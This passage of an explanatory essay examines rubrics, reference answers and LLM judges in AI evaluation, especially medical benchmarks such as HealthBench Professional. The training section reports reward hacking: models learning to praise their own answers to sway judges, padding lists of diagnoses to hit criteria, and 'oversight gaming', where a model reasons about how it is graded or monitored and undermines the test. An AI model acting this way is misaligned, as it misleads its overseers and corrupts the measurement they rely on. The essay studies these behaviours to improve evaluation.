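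(physicians' criteria met after − met before) / (physicians' criteria missed before).

Editing responses to meet Opus 5's rubrics made them meet an average of 11% of the physicians' criteria they had missed, or about one in nine. The gains from the other two models' rubrics were not detectably above zero. But when GPT-5.6 Terra edited its responses to fail every model-written criterion, they also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met.

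A likely explanation is that models and physicians agree about the basics, which a good response already covers, and differ about what would improve it. Model-written rubrics could therefore help a developer detect that a system has got worse, but are much less useful for finding what physicians think is missing. But edits that satisfied the physicians' rubrics did not reliably raise scores on the models' rubrics either. As with the documentation rubrics, some of the models' extra criteria may be valid.

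Other results from late 2026 also indicate that strong responses are hard to grade with rubrics. *GenRubric* (2026) reports that rubrics from general-purpose models barely reproduced experts' rankings of responses that were already good. The rank correlation was 0.19 for GPT-5.2 and 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though models trained to write rubrics did substantially better. *Rubricon* reports only 59.8% on RubricBench with an elaborate pipeline that tests and revises its criteria, even after leaving out pairs with nearly equal scores. GPT-5.1 wrote those rubrics, so the figure is weak evidence about the newest models. There has been progress on the narrower problem of rubrics that responses can exploit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 were exploitable, compared with 26% of those by GPT-5.4 mini.

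Imperfect rubrics can still be useful for training. *Rubricon* reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 20.5% higher on physicians' criteria after training on the pipeline's HealthBench rubrics. A small model probably has more basic omissions to fix than GPT-5.6 Terra. The pipeline also had access to a physician's response to each question, so some of the knowledge in its rubrics came from an expert. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gave a model physicians' rubrics for similar questions, and the rubrics it wrote became more like the physicians' own. Both methods reduce the experts' work but still depend on their knowledge.

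### When a rubric is a reference answer in parts

A rubric is a reference answer in parts if someone who knows nothing about the subject could mark responses with it. For example, if a criterion names the heart tracing and the troponin test, the judge only has to look for them in the response. Splitting the answer up allows partial credit and lets a response present the parts in any order, but it doesn't make the facts more reliable. If the rubric names the wrong test, responses that name the right one lose the point, as they would with a wrong answer key.

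Other criteria contain a decision instead of a fact. "Asks for the missing interest rate" determines which of two competent responses the judge should prefer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes unstated user expectations like this among the sources of criteria, along with explicit instructions, observed mistakes and professional standards. Another author might reasonably choose a different expectation, which would change the scores, though neither expectation could be wrong in the way a blood test can.

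When a criterion is as open as "substantive clinical workup", the grade is only as good as the judge's understanding of the case, even though an expert wrote the rubric.

Most rubrics mix all of these, and reading a rubric doesn't reliably show how much each contributes. Test-makers could measure this by extending Lin's experiment, having judges mark the same responses with the criteria alone, the reference answer alone, both, and neither. If a judge can mark a question accurately with neither, it already had the knowledge to do so, but if it needs the criteria or the reference answer, that knowledge came from whoever wrote them.

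## Whether a rubric can reward answers better than its author's

If the knowledge in a rubric comes from its author, a system that knows more than the author may have no way to show it. The argument has three steps:

- A response earns points only for what the author wrote down.
- Authors can't write down what they don't know.
- A response that goes beyond the author's knowledge therefore earns nothing extra, and it loses points if it contradicts a criterion.

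A criterion that specifies the answer can only reward an answer its author knew. If it requires a response to name a particular blood test, a response that names a newer and better test instead gets no points. An open criterion, such as "recommends the treatment with the best evidence of longer survival", can reward a treatment the author has never heard of, though it is then limited by what the judge knows.

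People can also describe what they want without being able to produce it. A physician can require a discharge letter to list every change of medicine, fit on one page and make sense to a patient with little schooling, and still struggle to write such a letter. Authors can also go beyond what they already know by looking things up, asking colleagues and reading responses from several models before they settle on the criteria.

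The conclusion also conflates scoring higher than the author's own answer with earning credit for something the author would never have thought of. Suppose an author lists ten things that a good response should do, but would remember only six of them when answering the question. A model that does nine of the ten scores 90%, while the author's own answer would score 60%. But the model gets no extra credit if it also does an eleventh thing that isn't on the author's list.

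### Physicians and models on HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench that covers how clinicians use chatbots. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), an independent review for medical staff, describes how 190 physicians in 50 countries built it. For each task, one physician created a conversation, wrote the rubric and rated how difficult the task would be for a model on a seven-point scale. A second physician reviewed the task, and a final adjudication round settled anything still unclear, so at least three physicians checked every example. The test has 525 tasks, chosen from 15,079 candidates. It uses HealthBench's point system, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

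OpenAI also had physicians answer the tasks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, they worked in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. They couldn't use AI. These are some of the scores in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
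| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians gives GPT-5.4 a medical search tool and reusable templates for documents such as referral letters. With these tools, GPT-5.4 scored 15.3 points higher than specialists on criteria that physicians had written.

This shows that a rubric can reward answers better than those experts would write. It doesn't quite show that the model beat the rubrics' authors, because OpenAI matched the physicians to tasks by specialty, not by whether they had written the rubric. An author who knew the criteria would probably have scored well above 43.7.

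The lead also varied a lot by type of task. The three types in OpenMFM's breakdown cover 91% of the test.

| Type of task | Share of tasks | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care consultations | 49% | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 27% | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 15% | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

Writing and documentation tasks account for more than half of the 15.3-point lead. GPT-5.4 without the clinical workspace did barely better than the physicians on those tasks, so most of the advantage probably came from the workspace rather than greater medical knowledge. The 8-point lead on consultations is better evidence about medical reasoning, since the workspace made no difference to it.

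The model's advantage also depended on difficulty. On typical tasks from physicians' routine use, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians scored 55.7. On difficult tasks from routine use, the difference was not statistically significant, so the model's advantage is uncertain on the cases where knowledge beyond a specialist's would matter most.

### Why specialists score so low

Recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising US physicians compared pairs of AI answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. The median time per submission was 127 seconds, and most people would need much longer to write a full answer to one of those questions. But two minutes is little time to read two answers and check a dose, so the speed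 doesn't show that the choices were right.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more direct comparison. Physicians wrote responses to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated these alongside responses from models, 3,500 in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model then available to free users, above the physicians. Its responses less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information the user had left out. So physicians can recognise answers they consider better than those their colleagues write.

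The same model, GPT-5.5 Instant, did worse than physicians on HealthBench Professional, scoring 38.4 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compared with the physicians' 43.7 in April. The panel had judged representative conversations, many of which may have been easy, while HealthBench Professional favors difficult clinical tasks. A claim that models answer better than doctors should therefore specify which questions it covers.

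Several authors can also know more together than any of them does alone. Suppose three physicians each independently think of 45% of what a perfect response would include. Together they cover 83% of it, just as several reference answers cover more than one does. If the rubric lists everything that any of them thought of, each physician's own answer scores only 45/83, or 54%.

HealthBench Professional probably pools less knowledge than this, because one physician wrote each rubric and the others reviewed it. But an answer can score low even without pooling, since under the same assumptions one physician's answer would contain only 45% of the items on another physician's list. The baseline of 43.7 may therefore partly reflect how differently good specialists answer the same question. A model that mentions more items will match more of any specialist's list.

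Format also helps the models. When OpenAI released the original HealthBench, it acknowledged that doctors don't usually write chat-style responses to medical questions, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Brief replies get no credit for what they leave out, as with the physicians' answers in ClinConsensus.

OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, which is a reason for caution, but the way it selected tasks worked against those models. About a third of the tasks came from physicians who were deliberately trying to make a model fail. Physicians also rated difficulty using OpenAI's models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Suppose a model and a physician are each right on 80% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated. If the test-makers kept only the questions the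 model got wrong, the model would score 0% and the physician 80%.

This selection makes the lead over physicians more convincing but comparisons with Claude or Gemini less reliable, because those models may have different weaknesses. Other choices could favor OpenAI. GPT-5.4 judged its own responses, and rubric authors who had seen an OpenAI model's response may have borrowed good points from it.

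### What the length penalty changes

Long responses have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. For HealthBench Professional the formula is

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500.

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character response (roughly 300 words) unchanged, subtracts 2.9 points at 3,000 characters and adds 4.4 at 500. OpenAI estimated the rate by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. According to OpenMFM, going from low to medium verbosity added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points, and the adjustment removes 3.8 of those points.

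The April scores already include this adjustment, so shorter answers alone don't explain why the physicians scored lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports later scores, with a steeper penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters for the original HealthBench.

| Test and model | Raw score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench Professional** | | | |
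| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |
| **HealthBench** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

On HealthBench Professional, Astra is now 21 points above the physicians' April score, if the grading has stayed the same. On the original HealthBench, the penalty reverses the order of the three, moving GPT-5.5 from the highest raw score to the lowest adjusted score.

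The penalty is reasonable on average, because few patients or clinicians want to read padding. But it also lowers scores for useful additions that the rubric's author didn't foresee, even when they contradict none of the criteria. For example, a 500-character warning about a rare drug interaction that no criterion mentions lowers a response's score by 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional and 2.99 on HealthBench. Without the penalty, the warning wouldn't lower the score.

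### Physicians editing the models' answers

For the original HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians write some responses from scratch and edit others written by models. With models from September 2024, the physicians' edits raised the scores, and the responses they wrote unaided scored lowest, according to The Decoder. By April 2025, unedited responses from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' responses. Digital Health Insights likewise reported that the physicians' responses were no longer significantly better than the newer models'.

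o3 scored only 60% on HealthBench, so the 2025 responses still left plenty to add by the standards of the physicians who wrote the rubrics. The editors had good drafts to work from, and many of the missing points must have been within a physician's knowledge, because other physicians had written them down.

This complicates the idea that recognition is easy. Choosing the better of two responses is easier than noticing what is missing from one, since the second response shows the reader what the first lacks. An editor with a single draft has nothing to compare it with. The editors may also have disagreed with the rubric writers about what to add, in which case an edit they considered an improvement might not raise the response's score.

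Raw HealthBench scores have risen little since then. Astra scored 56.9 in September 2026, below o3's 60 in 2025. This is unlikely to mean that Astra gives worse health advice, and differences in response length and test settings probably explain some of the gap. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, a level above which score differences mostly reflect noise rather than quality. It also finds that improvements on HealthBench Professional predict improvements on its other internal tests much better than improvements on HealthBench do.

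A noise ceiling can be far below 100%. If two physicians want incompatible things from a response, a model can only guess which of them wrote the rubric. The part of HealthBench that uses only consensus criteria has a ceiling closer to 100%. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all score between 95.5 and 95.6 on it after the length adjustment, so it no longer separates them.

### Ties at full marks

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two different responses that both get full marks. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction, and the only criterion awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Both responses mention it, so both get 9 out of 9. Both also explain that calcium carbonate forms, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds that calcium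 carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions.

Rezaei and colleagues prefer the response that claims the limewater test is specific, because the remark about solubility doesn't help the user. They describe this claim as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks. But the claim is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

A better response than either would warn the user about sulfur dioxide and suggest removing it first, for instance by bubbling the gas through acidified potassium permanganate. It would also score 9 out of 9, so the rubric wouldn't reward the improvement. If someone then added three points to the rubric for stating that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, the response with that false claim would score 12 out of 12, while the one that would have prevented the mistake would still score 9.

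### Rubrics drawn from clinical guidelines

Basing a rubric on medical guidelines is another way to go beyond one author's knowledge. A guideline committee reviews far more trials than most physicians have time to read, and its recommendations cite the evidence, so a reviewer can trace a criterion to its source.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, automated this for lung cancer. They started from a US guideline on non-small cell lung cancer and collected the papers that it cites, the papers those cite, and one further step back. They then froze the collection. For each question, an AI agent:

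1. specifies the kind of patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome that matter
2. searches the collection, starting with guidelines and moving on to weaker evidence only as needed
3. writes an answer and records how certain the evidence is
4. splits the answer into criteria, each with its source.

The published test has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. The positive criteria range from essential content to useful extras, and the negative ones from small factual slips to dangerous advice. Any dangerous advice fails the whole response.

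Freezing the evidence makes the rubrics reproducible, but it also makes them go out of date. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out papers that cite the guideline, which are the ones most likely to report something newer. The rubrics also penalize recommending a second-choice treatment when the first choice is suitable. If a guideline recommended drug A first, and a large trial a year later found that patients live longer on drug B, the rubric could still penalize an answer for recommending drug B.

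| Criterion | Points | Response based on the guideline | Response based on the new trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends drug A as the first treatment | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Orders the genetic test that predicts whether the drugs will work | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains the main side effects | +5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends drug B when drug A is suitable | −6 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | **20/20 = 100%** | **4/20 = 20%** |

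The response that recommends the better treatment loses 80 percentage points. Removing the penalty would raise its score only to 50%, because it would still miss the ten points for drug A. An open criterion, such as "recommends the treatment with the best current evidence", would give it full marks, but only if the judge knew about the trial.

Such cases are probably rare. Most responses that recommend a second-choice drug are wrong, so the penalty usually makes the score more accurate. But the penalty is least reliable for a system whose answers draw on new research that guideline committees haven't yet reviewed.

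*GAPS* also leaves out some questions on which a response could go beyond the guideline. Chen and colleagues dropped an invented patient's case when a model judged that the frozen evidence didn't support any decision in it. They kept seven questions with only partial support in the evidence, such as how to manage certain spots on the lung during pregnancy. GPT-5 averaged 0.45 on those and 0.72 on factual questions. There were only seven such questions, and their rubrics had to extrapolate from incomplete evidence, so the lower average could reflect weaker rubrics as well as weaker answers.

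### Training a model on a fixed rubric

Developers use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a request, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to use whatever earns points, including methods the rubric's author never considered.

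Some of those methods satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned during training to praise their own responses, for example by writing "The following advice is the most relevant". This often persuaded the judge that the advice was relevant. A better judge might ignore the praise, but some tricks would work even on a perfect judge. For example, a response that lists every possible cause of chest pain meets a criterion that requires it to mention a blood clot in the lung.

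The length penalty discourages this only slightly. Suppose a rubric has 40 positive points and one criterion gives 5 points for naming the right diagnosis. Meeting it raises the score by 12.5 percentage points. Adding a 250-character list of further diagnoses lowers the score by about 0.7 percentage points at the HealthBench Professional rate. The list therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 6% chance of including the diagnosis in the rubric. A criterion that required the most likely diagnosis and the reasons for it would be harder to satisfy this way.

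In its 2026 system card for Astra, OpenAI began describing a related behavior it calls oversight gaming. A model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test's purpose. OpenAI looks for this in the model's written reasoning, so it can miss cases where the model doesn't write the plan down.

Ties at the top of the scale also do more harm in training than in testing. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a training score needs to be most accurate for the best responses. If the score doesn't distinguish an excellent response from a good one, training doesn't favor the excellent one, whereas confusing a terrible response with a poor one matters little because training moves the model away from both. The paper proposes collecting strong responses from other models and having a language model use them to write the rubric, which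 it found highly effective in training.

This can add things the original author wouldn't have listed, if at least one of the other models produced them. Someone or something still has to decide which of the strong responses is best.

### Revising the rubric as the model improves

Rezaei and colleagues revise the rubric throughout training. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from criteria written by people and repeats these steps for each request:

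1. The current model and an earlier version of it each write eight responses.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs and lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns those differences into new criteria with points, then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. A judge scores the responses on the old and new criteria together, and the scores guide the next round of training.

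Comparing responses helps because it is easier to choose between two drafts than to find what is missing from one. The instructions also tell o3-mini to add criteria from its own knowledge only if they concern something in one of the responses, and to look for differences between real help and attempts to game the score.

The mathematical case for adding criteria is simple. Suppose the true value U of a response is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric's score R includes only those on the list. Each criterion is either met (f = 1) or not met (f = 0), so

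U − R = Σ wᵢfᵢ, summed over the criteria missing from the list.

If the missing criteria are worth six points in total, R can't be wrong by more than six points. Rezaei and colleagues prove that, in training, the error in each update is similarly at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding one of the missing criteria lowers this limit.

The proof assumes that every listed criterion matters and has the right weight. Awarding three points for the false claim about limewater would add a new error to R without removing the old ones. Adding criteria makes the score more accurate only if the added criteria are mostly right.

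In experiments with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% compared with training on the fixed rubrics. One test graded the trained models on new requests using only rubrics written by people. The models trained with OnlineRubrics still did better, so on balance the added criteria helped them meet human standards.

That result can't show whether the model learned anything from the added criteria that the human authors would have missed, because their rubrics had no points for it. To test that, people would have to judge whether each added criterion describes a real improvement. Checking the criteria against outside evidence, where it exists, would be better still.

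### Who approves a revision

No person approves the new criteria in OnlineRubrics. This may be acceptable in training, where a bad criterion affects one request among thousands and later tests can reveal the damage. But in a public benchmark, one bad criterion affects every system's score, and the people comparing those scores may never read the rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that unchecked automatic revision can ruin a checklist.

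The points, or weights, given to each criterion need approval too. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a way to set them without asking anyone for numbers. If a physician prefers an accurate but confusing response to a clear but less accurate one, that physician must give accuracy more weight than clarity. A program worked out which weights were consistent with each of 80 evaluators' first one to eight comparisons of this kind. Sometimes no weights were. After testing the results on 4,847 other records, the study concluded that weights obtained this way still need a separate check for errors.

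Revising a rubric after reading one model's responses can also bias it toward that model. Suppose two models each meet eight of ten criteria. A developer studies model A's responses, finds two good things that the rubric doesn't mention and adds a criterion for each. Model A now scores 10/12, or 83%, while model B, which meets neither new criterion, scores 8/12, or 67%. Both additions may be sound, but B's responses might have contained two equally good things that nobody looked for. A company that revises its test after reading its own model's responses can introduce this bias unintentionally. It would be fairer to draw proposed criteria from the responses of several companies' models and to hide from reviewers which model each came from.

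Physicians are the obvious choice to approve medical criteria, and they can add improvements they recognise when they see them. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria. A process like this can keep raising the standard for full marks above what any of those physicians would write alone.

Having reviewers approve revisions to a rubric works less well when a response contradicts what the reviewers believe. Suppose 1,000 responses contradict a criterion and 20 of them are right. If a reviewer accepts 80% of the right responses but also 10% of the wrong ones, perhaps because they sound convincing, the reviewer will approve 16 good revisions and 98 bad ones, and the rubric will get worse. Requiring approval from two reviewers who make independent mistakes would leave about 13 good revisions and 10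 bad ones.

Reviewers who learned from the same guideline won't make independent mistakes, so adding a second one helps little. With drug B, both might reject the better treatment because it contradicts the advice they know. Reading the new trial would help them more than comparing opinions.

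## Judging without a reference answer

A test-maker who has no expert to write or approve a rubric can use reference-free judging, in which the judge decides what makes a response good. The method is inexpensive and works for almost any task because nobody has to write down what a good response contains.

Without a reference answer, a judge can score a single response, for example by marking it correct or incorrect or giving it a mark out of ten. It can also choose the better of two responses, and a system's score is then the share of comparisons it wins. Judges often favor the response in a certain position, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time.

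Choosing the better of two responses doesn't show whether either is right. In the earlier question about what £1,000 grows to in two years at 5% interest, the correct total is £1,102.50. If one response gives £1,100 and the other £1,105, a judge may still prefer one, though both are wrong. For an essay or a business plan, which has no single correct version, choosing the better of two is often easier than deciding whether one deserves a seven or an eight.

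Dropping the reference removes the problems of answer-key errors and unlisted correct answers in both forms. In the earlier question about angles between stars, a judge without the wrong reference could have worked out the ratio and given GPT-5.6-Sol its point. But if the judge had made the same mistake as the question's author, it would also have rejected the right answer.

### Questions the judge can't answer

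*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped make this kind of grading popular. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the responses. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which response was better 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

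It did much worse on mathematics. The team had GPT-4 compare two small models' answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, for 20 judgments.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Misgraded |
|---|---|
| Compare the answers | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the answers with a reference | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 had written the references itself, in a separate run without the other models' answers. So it could often solve the problems it misgraded, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Even when it solved the problem first, it sometimes repeated the mistakes in those answers.

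GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and these were easy questions. The result still separates two reasons for bad grading. The response may mislead the judge, or the judge may be unable to answer the question correctly. A reference that the judge writes itself can help only with the first problem.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) studied how a judge's lack of knowledge affects its grading. People labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect, including responses to a new set of difficult business and finance questions. Judges could agree well with these labels overall and still struggle on the questions they couldn't answer themselves. An average score hides this problem if the judge can answer most of the questions. The problem matters because the hardest questions are usually the ones that distinguish the strongest systems.

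Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped a lot. With good references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human labels better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by models. In Jhen-Ke Lin's exam experiment, judges without the official answer gave good marks to wrong answers they couldn't check.

### Using the judge's own answer as the reference

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, ran a larger test of references written by the judge, using 11 judges and 21 tasks of 100 questions each. Three weaker models answered each question, and the judges marked the answers correct or incorrect. The ordinary instructions already told the judge to solve the question before giving a verdict. In the new method, the judge answered the question separately and then received its own answer as the reference.

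With the ordinary instructions, each judge overestimated the share of correct answers by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points. The judges often marked wrong answers correct even when they had answered the question correctly themselves. On such questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, their F1 was 0.46 to 0.75. When they were given their own answers as references, it rose to between 0.78 and 0.97.

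The new method made the judge's grading worse when the judge's own answer was wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved grading overall once the judge answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other tests.

A judge that answers 80% of a test's questions correctly and grades strictly by its own answers works like an answer key with 20% of its answers wrong. Unlike typical errors in an answer key, these come from a language model, so other language models, especially those from the same family, may well make the same errors and earn undeserved points.

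A judge can grade better than this when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the earlier problem about numbers m and n, it might never find the pair (9, 2), but it can easily check that 17 divides 85. If it relies on its own incomplete list of pairs instead, it will reject a correct answer that it could have verified.

With ordinary instructions, a judge's ability to answer a question only weakly predicted whether it would grade an answer correctly. After adjusting for whether the graded answer was right, Lin and colleagues found a correlation below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and test. *No Free Labels* found a much stronger connection. The difference may come partly from how lenient the judges were, because a judge that passes almost everything is right about correct answers whether or not it knows the subject. Using the judge's own answers as references raised the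 correlation by about 0.35 on average. This makes it easier to predict which judges will grade well, but it also makes the grading depend more on what the judge can answer.

### When a judge overrules the reference

A judge doesn't always rely on a reference that someone else supplies. Lee and colleagues tested this with 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For the question "who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*", they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an actor. The judge's task was to decide whether a response agreed with the reference, so it should have accepted a response that named Bing Russell.

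The table shows how often two judges accepted responses that matched a randomly chosen wrong reference.

| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, questions people typed into a search engine | 26.8% | 98.7% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 14.0% | 98.8% |
| PopQA, facts about people, places and works | 43.3% | 99.2% |
| FreshQA, including facts that change over time | 34.6% | 98.5% |

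Across all responses, including those that didn't match the reference, the swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 to 49 percentage points and GPT-5's by less than 3. When the wrong references were plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 8 to 22 points.

GPT-4o could follow the procedure when the reference matched its own answer. Its loss almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with that answer, even though it contradicted the original reference. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34, but having it reason before the verdict increased the loss to 66. In the 50 failures the team inspected, GPT-4o used outside knowledge in its written reasoning to reject the reference.

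Most people would want a grader to object to a wrong reference such as Bing Russell. Overruling a wrong reference can also keep a right answer from being marked wrong, as when Omni-Judge accepted the pair missing from Omni-MATH's key. Overruling is most dangerous when an expert has written the reference to correct a common mistake, because a judge that makes the same mistake may reject the correct reference. A score from a judge like GPT-4o reflects both the reference author's knowledge and the judge's, in unknown proportions, whereas GPT-5 follows the reference almost completely, including its errors.

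### References where no single answer is right

For requests such as summarising an article, a reference can only be an example of a good response. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such examples help. They had 11 judges pick the better response in each pair from five datasets that people had already labelled. Four datasets cover conversation and following instructions, and the fifth covers summaries.

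| What the judge received | Matched the human choice |
|---|---|
| No reference, with the team's own instructions | 73.7% |
| Its own response as the reference | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's response, used in the same way | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's response, with detailed instructions for using it | 79.1% |

Simply replacing the judge's own response with one from a stronger model barely helped. The larger gain came from also instructing the judge to check facts against the reference and compare how well each response did the task. With references, judges agreed with one another 81.4% of the time, compared with 76.6% without them.

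Weak judges benefited most from the references. Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B gained only 0.3 points and Qwen 2.5 14B lost 0.9. This suggests that the references mostly supplied knowledge or standards that the weaker judges lacked. In a smaller test, human-edited references also improved stronger judges.

The same instructions told judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This probably helps on average, because much of what models add is padding. But a response can lose for containing something useful that GPT-4o left out, so the reference again limits how good a response can be.

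Shi and colleagues also used references in training, where a model judged its own responses and learned from the ones it preferred. They gave Llama 3 8B references from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. The trained model scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, which compares responses with GPT-4's, versus 67.5 when it judged without references during training. With references from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the scores were 44.4 and 42.6. The references were especially useful for coding and mathematics, where a response can contain a definite mistake.

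### Comparing a system with an expert

A reference can also be one of the answers being judged. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected work tasks, such as preparing legal documents, engineering designs and care plans, from professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and each task came with an expert's finished work. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared this work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

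At launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%, according to OpenAI's announcement of that model.

A system graded on whether its response matches an expert's answer can at best equal the expert. If the grader instead judges which of the two is better, the system can beat the expert, and it can use an approach the expert never considered. A mistake in the expert's work also doesn't make a correct response lose, provided the grader notices it.

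Comparisons with a fixed opponent still have a maximum, since a system that beats the expert on every task scores 100% whether its work is slightly better or far better. Test-makers can avoid this by comparing systems with each other. Chatbot Arena does so by having users choose between responses from two unnamed models, and it turns the results into ratings. On the usual rating scale, a system that is d points ahead of another wins with probability

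1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons. If system A leads the expert by 400 points and system B leads A by another 400, B should beat the expert 99% of the time. A third system 400 points above B would beat the expert 99.9% of the time. These win rates against the expert are hard to tell apart, but each system should beat the one below it 91% of the time. The ratings have no fixed maximum, but they depend on one number being enough to describe a system's strength, which may not be true when systems are good at different things.

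They also depend on the graders. In GDPval, human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. As a rough illustration, ignore ties and suppose that each grader recognises the better work with probability a and makes independent mistakes. Two graders then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If graders agree with each other 71% of the time, a is about 0.82. A system whose work is better on every task would then win only 82% of the comparisons, and one whose work is better on 70% of tasks would win 63%. Graders should make fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious, so this limit can rise as systems improve, but it may fall if graders can't recognise the improvements. An AI grader that OpenAI tested on GDPval agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

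### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal is especially hard to judge because much of its value depends on results that nobody has yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover.

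Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded the proposals. Four of them scored each question's three proposals separately on a scale from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also recorded how confident they were.

This process was necessary because the researchers disagreed so much. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

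They estimated that human researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. Many of the pairs combine proposals from different questions, which often had no researcher in common besides the one who supplied the label. The team therefore took a score for each proposal from someone who hadn't discussed it with that researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. The estimate is 83% when limited to pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify.

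The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but most models did not improve with it. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

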